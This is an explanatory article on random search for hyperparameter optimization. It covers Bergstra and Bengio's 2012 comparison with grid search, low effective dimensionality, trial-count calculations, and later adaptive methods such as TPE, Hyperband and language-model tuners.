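# Random search for hyperparameter optimization

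## How grid search and random search choose trials

Hyperparameters are the settings of a machine learning algorithm, such as the learning rate, that someone must fix before training starts. Random search chooses them by drawing combinations at random, training a model with each, and keeping the best. Grid search tries every combination of a few values per setting. Bergstra and Bengio (2012) compared the two methods in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, when grid search and tuning by hand were the usual practice, and claimed that random search finds models as good or better in a small fraction of the computing time. Their explanation was that only a few hyperparameters make much difference on any one data set, so grid search uses most of its trials to vary hyperparameters that hardly matter.

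*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) traces grid search to the statistician R. A. Fisher's work on experimental design in the 1930s, and random search to work on global optimization in the 1950s. In 2012, Bergstra and Bengio added the argument about which hyperparameters matter, and experiments to support it.

### The search problem

Training adjusts a neural network's weights to fit the data but does not change its hyperparameters. Bengio's *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) defines a hyperparameter as a variable that one sets before applying the algorithm to the data and that the algorithm does not itself select. Examples include the number of units in a hidden layer, the strength of a penalty on large weights, and the learning rate, which scales each change that training makes to the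 weights.

A trial is one training run with one choice of hyperparameters, followed by scoring the trained network on validation data. Practitioners set this data aside and do not use it in training. The result is the trial's validation score. They don't choose hyperparameters by training loss because it can favor settings that let the network memorize its training examples. For example, a penalty on large weights is meant to prevent memorization, but training loss is usually lowest with no penalty, so a search guided by training loss would switch the penalty off.

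After many trials, the best validation score is too optimistic, because some trials score well partly by luck and choosing the highest score favors them. Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021) warn in *Hyperparameter Optimization* that reporting this score as the model's expected performance gives a biased estimate. An unbiased estimate requires a third dataset, the test data, which was not used for training or for choosing the trial.

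Bergstra and Bengio write Ψ(λ) for the average loss on the validation data after training with hyperparameters λ, and they call Ψ the response function. Nobody has a usable formula for it. To learn its value at λ one has to train a model with λ, which can be slow. Dive into Deep Learning's *What Is Hyperparameter Optimization?*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of an image-recognition network that takes more than two hours to train on a rented cloud machine, so that ten trials in sequence take about a day. The value is noisy too, because training starts from random weights. In practice the search for the best λ therefore shrinks to something modest. One chooses T points from the search space (the values that a search may try, with the distribution from which it draws them), runs a trial at each, and returns the best:

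λ̂ = the λ(i) with the lowest Ψ(λ(i)), for i = 1, …, T

Grid search and random search differ only in how they choose the T points.

### The two procedures

A grid search takes a short list of values for each hyperparameter and runs a trial for every possible combination, so the number of trials is the product of the lengths of the lists. Three learning rates, two layer sizes and four penalties make 24 trials. Four values for each of seven hyperparameters make 4^7 = 16,384 trials, which would take one machine nearly four years at two hours each, and an eighth hyperparameter would multiply that by four. Four values is a modest number, and Bengio considers three too few for a numerical hyperparameter, even when the middle value scores best, because the scores are noisy.

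Random search uses a distribution for each hyperparameter instead of a list of values. The distribution might be a range for a number, or equal odds for a choice between two activation functions. Each trial uses one value drawn independently from each distribution. The search runs trials until the tuning budget runs out, then keeps the one with the best validation score. *Tuning the hyper-parameters of an estimator*, part of the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, points out that the budget can be any number of trials, regardless of how many hyperparameters there are.

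Learning rates are usually drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale. Good rates can differ by several orders of magnitude from problem to problem, and the ratio between two rates is a better guide than the difference to how differently they will behave. In Bengio's example, rates of 0.01 and 0.011 are likely to give very similar results, while 0.001 and 0.002 could give quite different ones, although both pairs differ by 0.001. For a range from 0.0001 to 1, one draws u uniformly between −4 and 0 and sets the learning rate to 10^u, so that each factor of ten gets about a quarter of the trials. Uniform draws on the raw scale would put about 90% of the trials between 0.1 and 1, and fewer than one in a thousand below 0.001. Spacing grid values as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 follows the same logic.

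### Low effective dimensionality

Suppose the response function Ψ takes two hyperparameters, x and y, but depends almost entirely on x, so Ψ(x, y) ≈ g(x). Bergstra and Bengio say that such a function has low effective dimensionality.

Bergstra and Bengio compare grid search and random search using nine trials on a square, with the important hyperparameter x on the horizontal axis. In a 3 by 3 grid, the three trials in each column have the same x. The nine training runs therefore test only three values of the hyperparameter that matters, and the other six runs add almost no information. Nine random points cover the square less evenly, but they test nine different values of x.

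Suppose the good values of x form a band one tenth as wide as the range, in an unknown place, and y makes no difference. Each random trial misses the band with probability 0.9, so the probability that at least one of nine trials hits it is 1 − 0.9^9, or about 61%. A 3 by 3 grid, with its points at the centers of the cells, tests only three values of x, at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 of the range. If the band is equally likely to lie anywhere inside the range, its left edge can fall anywhere in the first nine tenths. The band contains a grid value when that edge lies in one of three stretches, each a tenth of the range long, so the grid hits the band with probability 0.3/0.9, or about 33%. Nine evenly spaced values of x, with y fixed, would hit it about 90% of the time.

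Random search is useful because one usually doesn't know which hyperparameter matters. Someone who knew that it was x should put an even grid on x and hold y fixed. Trying nine values of y with x fixed at its midpoint hits the band only about 11% of the time, so choosing which hyperparameter to vary by coin toss succeeds about 51% of the time, still less often than random search. Experience with other problems is a doubtful guide, since in the 2012 experiments the hyperparameters that mattered changed from one data set to the next.

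Random search loses its advantage if both hyperparameters matter equally. Suppose the good region is a square whose sides are a third of each range. The points of the 3 by 3 grid are also a third of the range apart, so the square contains one of them wherever it lies. A random trial hits the square with probability 1/9, and at least one of nine does so with probability 1 − (8/9)^9, about 65%. Franceschi and colleagues describe the underlying weakness as "unlucky runs", in which random draws leave whole regions unsampled. In a square cut into quarters, a 2 by 2 grid puts one trial in each quarter, but four random draws do so with probability 3/32, about 9%.

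Bergstra and Bengio found both patterns in a simulation. They hid a target that filled 1% of a cube in three or five dimensions, repeated this for 100 targets, and counted how many each method found with 1 to 512 trials. When the target was itself a cube, certain grids did better than every other method, though most grids did worst. When the target had random proportions, often long in some directions and thin in others, no grid was competitive. A long thin target that contains one grid point tends to contain several in a row, and the extra hits don't help. This depends on the target lying parallel to the axes. If the target were tilted, a grid could come close to random search, depending on the angle. The case against grids therefore depends partly on the claim that the directions in which the response function is flat tend to be those of single hyperparameters rather than mixtures of them.

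### How many random trials are enough

Random search's chance of success in that simulation did not depend on the target's shape, only on its size, and this makes it easy to calculate. Let v be the good share of the search space, that is, the probability that a single draw lands in the good region. One trial misses with probability 1 − v. The trials are independent, so T of them all miss with probability (1 − v)^T, and the chance of at least one hit is

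1 − (1 − v)^T

Brooks (1958), in *A Discussion of Random Methods for Seeking Maxima*, used elementary probability to calculate how many trials random search needs. For a 95% chance that at least one trial lands in the best fraction v of the search space, the number of trials T must be at least log(0.05)/log(1 − v). This is 59 trials for the best 5% of the space and 299 for the best 1%, regardless of the number of hyperparameters.

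Fifty-nine random trials will probably include one from the top twentieth of the search space, but if the space is badly chosen, even its top twentieth may be poor. No search method can find values outside the space. Bengio advises looking beyond the edge of a range whenever the best trial lies near it. Noise in the validation scores can also cause a worse trial to be selected over the one from the top twentieth.

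The share v depends on the distribution as well as the range. Suppose learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01 are good and the range runs from 0.0001 to 1. On a log scale, the good rates make up a quarter of the space, and 11 trials give a 95% chance of trying at least one good rate. On the raw scale, they make up about 0.9% of the space, and it takes 332 trials to get the same chance.

The fraction v of the search space that gives good results shrinks quickly when several hyperparameters have to be right at once. If k of them must each fall in a good tenth of their range, then v = 10^−k, and a 95% chance of at least one good trial takes 29 trials for k = 1, 299 for k = 2 and 2,995 for k = 3. The number of trials random search needs therefore still grows exponentially, but with the number of hyperparameters that matter rather than the total number in the search space.

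Either grid search or random search can need fewer trials, depending on how many of the hyperparameters matter. Ten evenly spaced values always hit a band that covers a tenth of the range. If the search space has three hyperparameters and all three matter, a grid of 1,000 trials is certain to succeed, while random search needs 2,995 trials for a 95% chance. If the space also includes four hyperparameters that make no difference, and the person running the search doesn't know this, the grid grows to ten million trials, while random search still needs 2,995.

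### What independent trials make easier

Bergstra and Bengio also recommend random search for practical reasons, most of which follow from the independence of its trials. No trial needs another's result, so the trials can run in parallel on any free machines, as they can in a grid search. But random search is easier to change partway through. The first 40 trials of a planned 100 are themselves a complete random search, whereas a grid search that works through its combinations in order and stops after 40 may have tried none of the learning rates in the upper half of the grid.

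To extend a random search, one draws more trials. Extending a grid from three values to four on each of seven hyperparameters increases it from 2,187 trials to 16,384, and if the values are evenly spaced, few of the old trials belong to the new grid. If a machine fails during a random search, one can rerun its trial or drop it, whereas dropping a trial from a grid search leaves the grid incomplete.

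Adaptive search, which uses earlier results to choose later trials, is less convenient in this respect but may need fewer trials. It also ties the choice of trials to one measure of success. When scores don't influence which trials are run, one can change the objective afterwards and look for the best trial under the new one without running anything again. Google's *Quasi-random search*, a page of tuning advice, makes this point about a close relative of random search.

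## The 2012 experiments and how practice changed

Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with earlier grid searches on the same eight sets of small images. Hugo Larochelle and colleagues, including Bergstra and Bengio, had trained several kinds of model on these images in 2007. They chose the hyperparameters of their neural networks with grids that averaged 100 trials per data set.

All the images are 28 by 28 pixels. Five of the data sets contain handwritten digits. One of these has plain digits, and the other four add rotation, a noisy background, a photographic background, or both rotation and a photographic background. The task in two more sets is to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, and the task in the last is to tell whether a white shape is convex.

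### Eight random trials against a grid of 100

The networks had a single hidden layer and seven hyperparameters: the number of hidden units, the activation function, two settings for the initial weights, the penalty on large weights, the learning rate, and the point at which it starts to fall. Two more hyperparameters controlled preprocessing, which rescales or compresses the images before training. For each data set, Bergstra and Bengio ran 256 random trials over all nine. Of these, 71 happened to use unprocessed images, so they served as a random search over the original seven hyperparameters.

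Bergstra and Bengio estimated what much shorter searches would have achieved by dividing a search of 256 trials into smaller ones. Because the trials are independent, they can be treated as 32 separate searches of 8 trials, or 64 searches of 4. The efficiency curve plots the test accuracy of the best model from each short search against the length of the search. Its lower edge rises steeply because a longer search is less likely to consist entirely of bad trials. Anyone who repeats the experiment can also use the curve to check for faults. On one of the rectangle data sets, four initial trials that all stay below 70% accuracy suggest a fault somewhere other than the hyperparameters.

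With seven hyperparameters, random searches of 8 trials matched or beat the grids of about 100. With all nine, random search needed 32 trials to beat the grids consistently, because many ways of preprocessing the images hurt performance. At 64 trials, it found better models than those from the smaller space. Extending the grids in the same way would have taken many more trials, since adding four levels of compression alone would have raised the average from 100 to 500.

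The data sets differed considerably in difficulty. On the plain digits, searches of 4 or 8 trials often did as well as far longer ones, and Bergstra and Bengio inferred that roughly a quarter or an eighth of the search space gave near-best results. By the hit-probability formula, eight trials have about a 66% chance of landing at least once in a region that covers an eighth of the space. On the convex shapes and the rotated digits over photographs, repeated searches of the same length still gave considerably different results, even at 16 or 32 trials.

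The evidence is weaker than 256 trials per data set suggests. Seventy-one trials can be divided into only eight searches of 8 trials each, and 256 into only four searches of 64. The networks were also tiny by current standards. The grids came from an earlier study, so the two search spaces were only roughly the same. For example, one of the two rules that Bergstra and Bengio used for scaling the initial weights dates from 2010, three years after the grid searches.

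Bergstra and Bengio also scored their searches differently. With 2,000 validation images and an accuracy near 80%, a validation score has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so any of several trials could be the best. Researchers usually report the test score of the trial with the highest validation score. Bergstra and Bengio instead averaged the test scores, weighting each trial by its estimated probability of being the best. This average tends to be slightly lower than the usual figure, so the difference in scoring probably put random search at a disadvantage.

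Comparing random search with one grid doesn't show how far the best random trial falls short of the best available setting. *ExaTune* (Dick and Lonsway, 2026) measured that shortfall by running every point of some very fine grids, 285,080 points in all, for small models such as decision-tree ensembles. Over seven data sets, the best of 100 random trials scored on average 0.0022 below the best point on the grid. That average is a rough guide because it mixes classification scores with squared errors, and it can hide hard cases. For a model that predicts gestational diabetes, fewer than five of the 4,862 grid points scored close to the top, and 100 random trials would include the best one only about 2% of the time.

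### Which hyperparameters mattered

Bergstra and Bengio attributed their result to low effective dimensionality, and checked this by fitting a Gaussian process to the trials from each data set. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the score of a new trial from the scores of similar trials. For a hyperparameter with its range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the similarity of two values a and b is

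exp(−((a − b)/l)²)

and the similarity of two trials is the product of these terms over all the hyperparameters. Each hyperparameter has its own length scale l, and fitting the model means finding the length scales that best account for the scores. If l is 0.5, two values half the range apart have a similarity of 0.37. If l is 5, their similarity is 0.99, which means that moving the hyperparameter half way across its range barely changes the score. Bergstra and Bengio therefore took 1/l as the hyperparameter's relevance. Because the fitting can settle on different answers, they repeated it 50 times for each data set, with a random 80% of the trials and new starting values each time.

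Bergstra and Bengio estimated from plots of the relevances, without a numerical cutoff, that between one and four hyperparameters mattered for each data set. The learning rate was always important, but which others mattered depended on the data set. The weight penalty mattered for the convex shapes and the rotated digits, the number of hidden units for the plain rectangles, and the timing of the learning rate's decay for the rectangles with photographs. A grid with four values for each of four hyperparameters needs 256 trials, and it would have to vary a different set of hyperparameters for each data set.

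The data sets with one or two important hyperparameters were also the easiest to tune. They often needed only two random trials for a reasonable result, while data sets with three or four important hyperparameters needed at least eight trials. This fits the explanation, but the pattern covers only seven data sets (the rotated digits over photographs are in neither group), and the measurements of importance and tuning difficulty come from the same trials.

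Later studies have also mostly found that a few hyperparameters account for most of the sensitivity. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 controllers for simulated robots and video games from recorded behavior, using ten algorithms and 114 data sets. Most algorithms were sensitive mainly to one to three hyperparameters, and which ones often changed with the data set. For one algorithm with 12 hyperparameters, the top three accounted for a median of 74.5% of the total sensitivity, compared with 25% under an even split. On Atari games, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm tested. On continuous control tasks, such as moving a robot arm, another hyperparameter often mattered most, such as the number of hidden units.

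Omi and colleagues measured sensitivity by the rank correlation between a hyperparameter's value and the score. This measure can miss a hyperparameter whose best value lies in the middle of its range, because the score rises and then falls, leaving the correlation near zero. Learning rates often behave this way. Some of the apparent changes in sensitivity between data sets may therefore reflect where the best value fell in the range.

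Functional ANOVA avoids that problem. The method, as described in *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026), fits a model such as a random forest to the completed trials, then calculates how much of the variation in predicted scores over the whole search space comes from each hyperparameter. It can also separate the effects of combinations of hyperparameters. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) applied it to grid searches over five hyperparameters on a regression benchmark. The learning rate dominated, followed by the shape of its schedule, and weight decay (a way of shrinking the weights during training) had almost no importance. But the grid contained only three values of weight decay, 0, 0.00001 and 0.01. A hyperparameter's importance score depends on the range searched, so a wider range could change the score.

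Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, estimated effective dimensionality from random search alone. They ran 1,024 random trials on each of three networks: a small language model, a larger one that they fine-tuned to classify pairs of sentences, and an image classifier. They argue that the average loss near the best hyperparameters is shaped like a quadratic bowl. If the bowl curves in d directions and is flat in the rest, d is the effective dimensionality, and the probability that a random trial comes within ε of the best loss is proportional to ε^(d/2). Halving ε then halves the probability when d is 2, but divides it by eight when d is 6. They could therefore estimate d from how quickly trials become rarer as the loss approaches its best value, after allowing for noise. Their formula matched the best 34% to 57% of the trials, depending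 on the network, and they state that d is always lower than the number of hyperparameters in the search.

The bowl could be flat along a direction that changes several hyperparameters at once, such as raising the learning rate and the batch size together. A grid might then do nearly as well as random search, as with the tilted targets in the simulation, so a low d alone is not enough to conclude that a grid would fail.

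The finding that few hyperparameters matter is better supported than any particular ranking of them. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025) compared three importance measures, including functional ANOVA, on the same tuning results for agents that play the video game Doom, and found their rankings largely inconsistent. One reason is that functional ANOVA covers the whole search space, including regions where training fails, while one of the other measures considered only the top 10% of trials.

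### Points spread more evenly than random draws

Random points leave gaps and clumps. A quasi-random sequence avoids both without returning to a grid. It is a deterministic list of points in which each new point tends to fall in a gap left by the earlier ones. In one dimension, the simplest Halton sequence runs 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8. For a second hyperparameter, it uses thirds instead of halves (1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9 and so on), so the points cover each range evenly and never line up in columns. Sobol sequences serve the same purpose but are constructed differently. A Latin hypercube, a related design for a fixed number of trials T, divides each range into T equal slices and puts exactly one trial in each.

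Bergstra and Bengio also tested these designs in their simulation with hidden targets that fill 1% of the space. Latin hypercubes did no better than random draws. Sobol points found the target a few percentage points more often than random draws throughout, with the largest lead between 100 and 300 trials, where random search's chance of success climbs from 63% to 95%. With fewer trials, Sobol points hardly differ from random ones, and with more, random search nearly always succeeds.

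Quasi-random sequences cover the search space slightly better than random points but are less convenient. Their points are not independent, so one cannot split a long search into short ones to draw an efficiency curve, and a failed trial leaves a gap in the coverage. Bergstra and Bengio also expected little benefit when there are many hyperparameters and the budget is small. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) still used Halton sequences of 100 configurations in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, for the sweeps in which they found the learning rate and momentum to be highly sensitive.

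### Deep belief networks

Random search did less well on the hardest problem in the 2012 paper, which was tuning deep belief networks. The layers of these networks are trained one at a time on unlabeled data, then together on the labeled task. Each layer has eight hyperparameters and the network as a whole has eight more, so a three-layer network has 32. A full grid is infeasible, since even two values for each hyperparameter would take more than four billion trials.

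Larochelle and colleagues had tuned these networks by combining small grid searches with judgment. They fixed the size of the network, tried a few learning rates, narrowed the range, and then considered larger networks. This took an average of 41 trials per data set, ranging from 13 to 102. Bergstra and Bengio ran 128 random trials on each data set and compared the best model with the three-layer network that Larochelle and colleagues had tuned. The table lists the outcomes alongside the number of hyperparameters that had mattered for the simpler neural networks.

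| Data set | Hyperparameters that mattered (simple network) | Random search against expert search (deep belief network) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 1 or 2 | Equal |
| Digits on noise | 1 or 2 | Worse |
| Digits on photographs | 1 or 2 | Worse |
| Rotated digits | 3 or 4 | Equal |
| Rotated digits on photographs | Not grouped | Worse |
| Rectangles | 3 or 4 | Equal |
| Rectangles with photographs | 1 or 2 | Equal |
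| Convex shapes | 3 or 4 | Better |

Random search was better on one data set, equal on four and worse on three. These counts follow the body of Bergstra and Bengio's paper, which is more reliable than the abstract because it names all eight data sets. In the abstract, they give the total as seven, with one win and four ties.

Random search lost more often than it won, even though it used about three times as many trials. The researchers doing the expert search also carried lessons from one data set to the next, an advantage that the trial counts leave out. Their search covered some larger networks too, with up to 6,000 units in the third layer, compared with 4,000 for random search. But the efficiency curves point to a more basic difficulty with random search. Even searches of 64 trials or more varied noticeably in their results, which suggests that the best regions were too small for independent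 draws to find reliably. Bergstra and Bengio concluded that the experts gained more from learning as they went than they lost by using grids at each step. They saw adaptive search as the most promising way forward, and researchers had already applied it to deep belief networks in 2011.

### What researchers use

In 2012, Bergstra and Bengio cited scikit-learn, then called scikits.learn, as an example of software that relied on grid and manual search. The library added a random search class in version 0.14, released in August 2013. Hyperopt, the Python library that contained the code for the 2012 simulation, offers random search alongside adaptive methods.

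Bergstra and Bengio also hoped that researchers would judge new search methods against random search instead of grid search. Specialists in hyperparameter search now commonly do. Dick and Lonsway compare four methods, including random search, with their full grids, and Lourie and colleagues call random search a simple standard for comparing models. The argument for random search also appears in teaching material in other fields. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of six hyperparameters and a budget of 60 trials, where a grid with only two values of each would need 64.

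Most other researchers were slower to change. Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020), in *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, asked authors at two leading machine learning conferences about their experiments. Nearly all respondents with empirical papers had tuned their hyperparameters, but seven years after the 2012 paper, almost half still did so by hand, and most of the automatic tuning used grid search. The response rates were 35.6% and 48.6%, so the exact shares are uncertain, and people who tune carefully may have been more likely to answer.

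A more recent count, from a narrower field, is even more lopsided. *Deep Configuration Performance Learning* (2024) reviewed 99 papers that use deep learning to predict how software will perform under different settings. The researchers tuned hyperparameters by hand in 63 of the papers, used grid search in 25, and used Bayesian optimization, a form of adaptive search, in two.

Grid search persists partly because many searches are small. In Bouthillier and Varoquaux's survey, the typical paper tuned three to five hyperparameters with fewer than 50 training runs. For three hyperparameters, 48 runs allow a grid of four, four and three values, which may be good enough. Bergstra and Bengio themselves called grid search reliable in one or two dimensions. With five hyperparameters, 48 runs allow little more than two values each, so the case for random search is much stronger.

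The amount of computation required is another reason, and the one Bouthillier and Varoquaux thought most likely. When each run needs a lot of it, researchers often tune one hyperparameter at a time. *Accelerating Muon with Spectral Residual Correction* (2026) compares four optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights during training. For each one, the researchers searched over learning rates with momentum fixed, then kept the best learning rate and tried two values of momentum. For the two larger of the three language models, each of these runs used a tenth of the full training budget. Searching in stages adds the numbers of values instead of multiplying them, so five learning rates and two momentum values take at most seven runs instead of ten. But the search can miss the best pair if the best learning rate depends on momentum.

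Tuning by hand needs no extra software, and Bergstra and Bengio acknowledged that it gives researchers some insight into how the response function behaves. Bischl and colleagues suggest that people avoid more sophisticated methods because they don't understand them well, doubt that the gain will justify the effort, or find it hard to define a good search space. Random search shares the last problem, since someone still has to choose the ranges.

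Grids also have uses besides finding the best model. Dick and Lonsway used one to map how scores change across the whole search space, and they recommend ordinary search methods to anyone who only wants a good configuration. Exhaustive grids are feasible up to about six hyperparameters, which rules out most deep learning. To isolate the effect of one hyperparameter among many, Bergstra and Bengio proposed a compromise in which researchers draw one set of random values for the others and reuse that set with every value of the hyperparameter under study.

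## Later search methods compared with random search

Random search does not use the results of earlier trials. Even if every trial with a high learning rate has failed, the next one is as likely as the first to use a high rate. Adaptive search methods use earlier results to choose new trials, and the best known of them is Bayesian optimization. DeepMind used it to set the hyperparameters of AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, and Franceschi and colleagues consider that tuning critical to AlphaGo's success.

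### Bayesian optimization

A model-based search usually begins with ten to thirty random trials, then fits a statistical model that predicts the loss anywhere in the search space. It uses the model to score candidates, runs a trial with the best one, and refits the model with the new result, repeating these steps until the tuning budget runs out. Scoring a candidate takes far less time than training a network, so the search can score a great many before each trial.

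The usual score is expected improvement. Let y* be the lowest loss so far. For a candidate x, the model gives a probability distribution for the loss y, and the expected improvement is

EI(x) = E[max(y* − y, 0)]

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a candidate might beat y*, with worse results counted as zero. Suppose y* is 0.20. Candidate A has a predicted loss of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and candidate B has a predicted loss of 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both predictions follow normal distributions, the expected improvement is about 0.004 for A and 0.012 for B. The search tries B, even though its predicted loss is higher, because B has a better chance of a large improvement.

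The Gaussian process, which Bergstra and Bengio had used to measure the relevance of hyperparameters, is a common choice of model. It gives a standard deviation along with each prediction, small near completed trials and large in unexplored regions. The time to fit it grows with the cube of the number of trials, but this rarely matters when each trial takes an hour. A more important drawback is that the trials are no longer independent. Machines working in parallel have to start new trials before earlier ones finish, so each choice is made with less information.

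### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

*Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues, 2011) introduced the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE). Whereas a Gaussian process predicts the loss from the hyperparameters, TPE estimates which hyperparameter values are typical of good trials and which are typical of bad ones.

TPE ranks the completed trials by loss and puts the best fraction γ in a good group and the rest in a bad group. Bergstra and colleagues set γ to 0.15, so 40 trials would give 6 good ones and 34 bad ones. The method then estimates two probability densities, ℓ(x) from the good trials and g(x) from the bad ones. Under this model, expected improvement is proportional to

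1 / (γ + (1 − γ) g(x)/ℓ(x))

This expression rises with the ratio ℓ(x)/g(x), so the best candidate has values common among good trials and rare among bad ones. Before each trial, Bergstra and colleagues drew 100 candidates from ℓ and ran the one with the highest ratio.

Suppose TPE is choosing between two activation functions, tanh and logistic, that start with equal odds, and that 5 of the 6 good trials and 14 of the 34 bad ones used tanh. TPE adds one imaginary trial of each function to both groups so that neither function's probability can fall to zero. For tanh, ℓ is 6/8 and g is 15/36, so ℓ/g is 1.8. For logistic, ℓ/g is about 0.43. Multiplying the expression above by γ gives the estimated probability that a new trial would be good, which is 24% with tanh and 7% with logistic.

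For a numerical hyperparameter, TPE places a bell curve on each value in the group and averages these curves with the original search distribution. Each curve is about as wide as the distance to the farther of its two neighbors, so the density is sharpest where trials cluster. Including the original distribution ensures that unexplored regions always have some chance of being sampled.

The "tree" in TPE refers to hyperparameters that exist only when others take certain values. For example, the width of a third layer has no meaning in a network with two layers, so TPE estimates its density only from trials that had a third layer. Because the original method treats hyperparameters one at a time, it can overlook a good combination whose individual values look ordinary.

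Bergstra and colleagues found random search unreliable for deep belief networks, on which it had lost to experts more often than it won. They tested both adaptive methods on two of the hardest data sets, with up to 200 trials per search. The table gives the test error of the best network from each search.

| Search method | Convex shapes | Rotated digits on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| TPE | 14.13% | 44.55% |
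| Gaussian process | 16.70% | 47.08% |
| Experts | 18.63% | 47.39% |
| Random search | 18.97% | 50.52% |

The experts still used the fewest trials, 82 on the convex shapes and 27 on the rotated digits. TPE also had one advantage in the comparison, because it could search beyond the initial ranges while the Gaussian process and random search could not. The paper reports random search's error on the convex shapes as 18.97% in its table but 17% in its discussion, and TPE's error is lower than both. A larger uncertainty is that each adaptive method ran only once per data set, and a second run might have given a different result.

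Bergstra and colleagues also warned that adaptive search can be slower than random search if its model leads it toward a local optimum, a point that is better than those around it but not the best overall.

### Stopping weak trials early

Successive halving saves computation by stopping bad trials early. It trains many random configurations briefly, drops the worst, and trains the rest for longer. For example, if a full training run takes 81 units of computation and each round keeps the best third, then 81 configurations get 1 unit each, 27 get 3, 9 get 9, 3 get 27, and the last one gets 81. Each round uses 81 units, so the whole procedure uses 405, as much as five full runs. If the remaining configurations resume from their saved weights instead of starting again, it uses only 297.

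The compute for five full random trials is therefore enough to sample 81 configurations. By the hit-probability formula, five trials have a 23% chance of including a configuration from the best 5% of the search space, and 81 have a 98% chance. But such a configuration drops out if it ranks 28th after one unit of training, even if it would have finished first. Configurations with low learning rates are vulnerable to this because they often improve slowly at first, and their loss may fall below that of higher rates only late in training.

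Lisha Li, Kevin Jamieson and colleagues introduced Hyperband in 2017 to deal with this problem. Hyperband runs several versions of successive halving, called brackets, which differ in how soon they start dropping configurations. In the example, the first bracket starts with 81 configurations. The next three start with fewer and give each configuration 3, 9 and 27 units, respectively, before the first cut. The last bracket trains five configurations fully, which is ordinary random search.

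All five brackets use roughly the same amount of computation, so about a fifth of Hyperband's computation goes to random search. Hyperband therefore needs at most about five times as much computation as random search to do equally well, however misleading the early scores are, provided the final choice is among fully trained models. This worst-case factor grows slowly, because the number of brackets increases only with the logarithm of the length of a full run. Hyperband is not guaranteed to beat random search, however, and if short runs rank configurations badly, most of the computation in the other four brackets may be wasted.

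BOHB, which Falkner, Klein and Hutter published in 2018, keeps Hyperband's brackets but draws most new configurations from a model similar to TPE's. Asynchronous successive halving promotes a configuration as soon as it ranks in the top third of those that have finished the same round, so machines don't wait for the slowest trial.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

When a full run is too expensive to repeat, developers can search on small models and transfer the settings to the full-size one. They cannot copy every value, because the best learning rate usually falls as a network gets wider. One solution is to find the best rate at several small sizes and extrapolate the trend. Another is to scale the initial weights and the learning rates with the network's width so that the best settings stay roughly the same. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues developed this approach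 in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). Settings that prevent memorization transfer less well, since their best values also depend on the amount of data.

Methods that tune hyperparameters on a small model and then transfer them to a larger one can still use random search on the small model. Trials there take less compute, so it is practical to run many of them.

### Random search as a baseline

By 2020, random search was an easy baseline to beat on ordinary tuning problems. In that year's Black-Box Optimization Challenge at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, entrants submitted programs that tuned standard models on hidden problems without human help. The organizers, Ryan Turner and colleagues, stated their conclusion in the title of their analysis, *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*.

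Neural architecture search automates the design of the network itself, such as which operations to use and how to connect them. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS, a leading specialized method, on one language benchmark and one image benchmark. Random search was a useful baseline because it showed how little ENAS added.

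The gap can be large on a harder tuning problem. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, March 2026) compared methods for tuning 14 hyperparameters of a language model with about 50 million parameters. Each method ran with three random seeds, with 24 hours of training time per run and five minutes per trial. The starting configuration had a loss of about 0.991 bits per byte on unseen text. On average, random search reduced this to 0.9873 and TPE reduced it to 0.9768, an improvement nearly four times as large.

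Random search ran out of memory in 56% of its trials, compared with 11% for TPE. Ferreira and colleagues argue that avoiding these failures mattered more than trying diverse settings. But a failed trial ended within 30 seconds, so random search still completed about 250 trials to TPE's 280. SMAC, another form of Bayesian optimization, ran out of memory in 36% of its trials and still reached 0.9778. Lost trials therefore explain little of the gap, most of which probably comes from the settings the adaptive methods chose in their successful trials. The size of the gap also depends on the search ranges, which the researchers set by hand and which allowed networks of 4 to 24 layers.

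On easier problems, random search can still do about as well as later methods. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, June 2026) compared search methods on eight small tabular data sets, using models such as random forests. After 40 trials, random search averaged 90.0% accuracy in cross-validation, TPE 90.1% and a Gaussian process 89.9%.

### Language models as search methods

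A language model can also choose the trials. It reads a description of the task and the results so far, then proposes the next configuration. LLMTuna, a tool released with *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), can also give the language model the training code and notes on how particular hyperparameters behave. TPE and random search cannot use such information. The tests below all date from 2026, and newer models have already replaced most of the language models tested.

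In the March test, Ferreira and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, tune the same 14 hyperparameters as a simple agent. It reached 0.9904, worse than random search. Almost none of its trials ran out of memory, but they stayed close to the starting configuration, with about an eighth of the spread of the random trials.

In tests on a single task, agents did better when they could rewrite the training code instead of choosing values from fixed ranges. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770 this way, about the same as TPE given the variation between seeds. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which Opus chose about 30% of the trials. The rest were chosen by CMA-ES, a conventional method that draws trials from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it toward better results.

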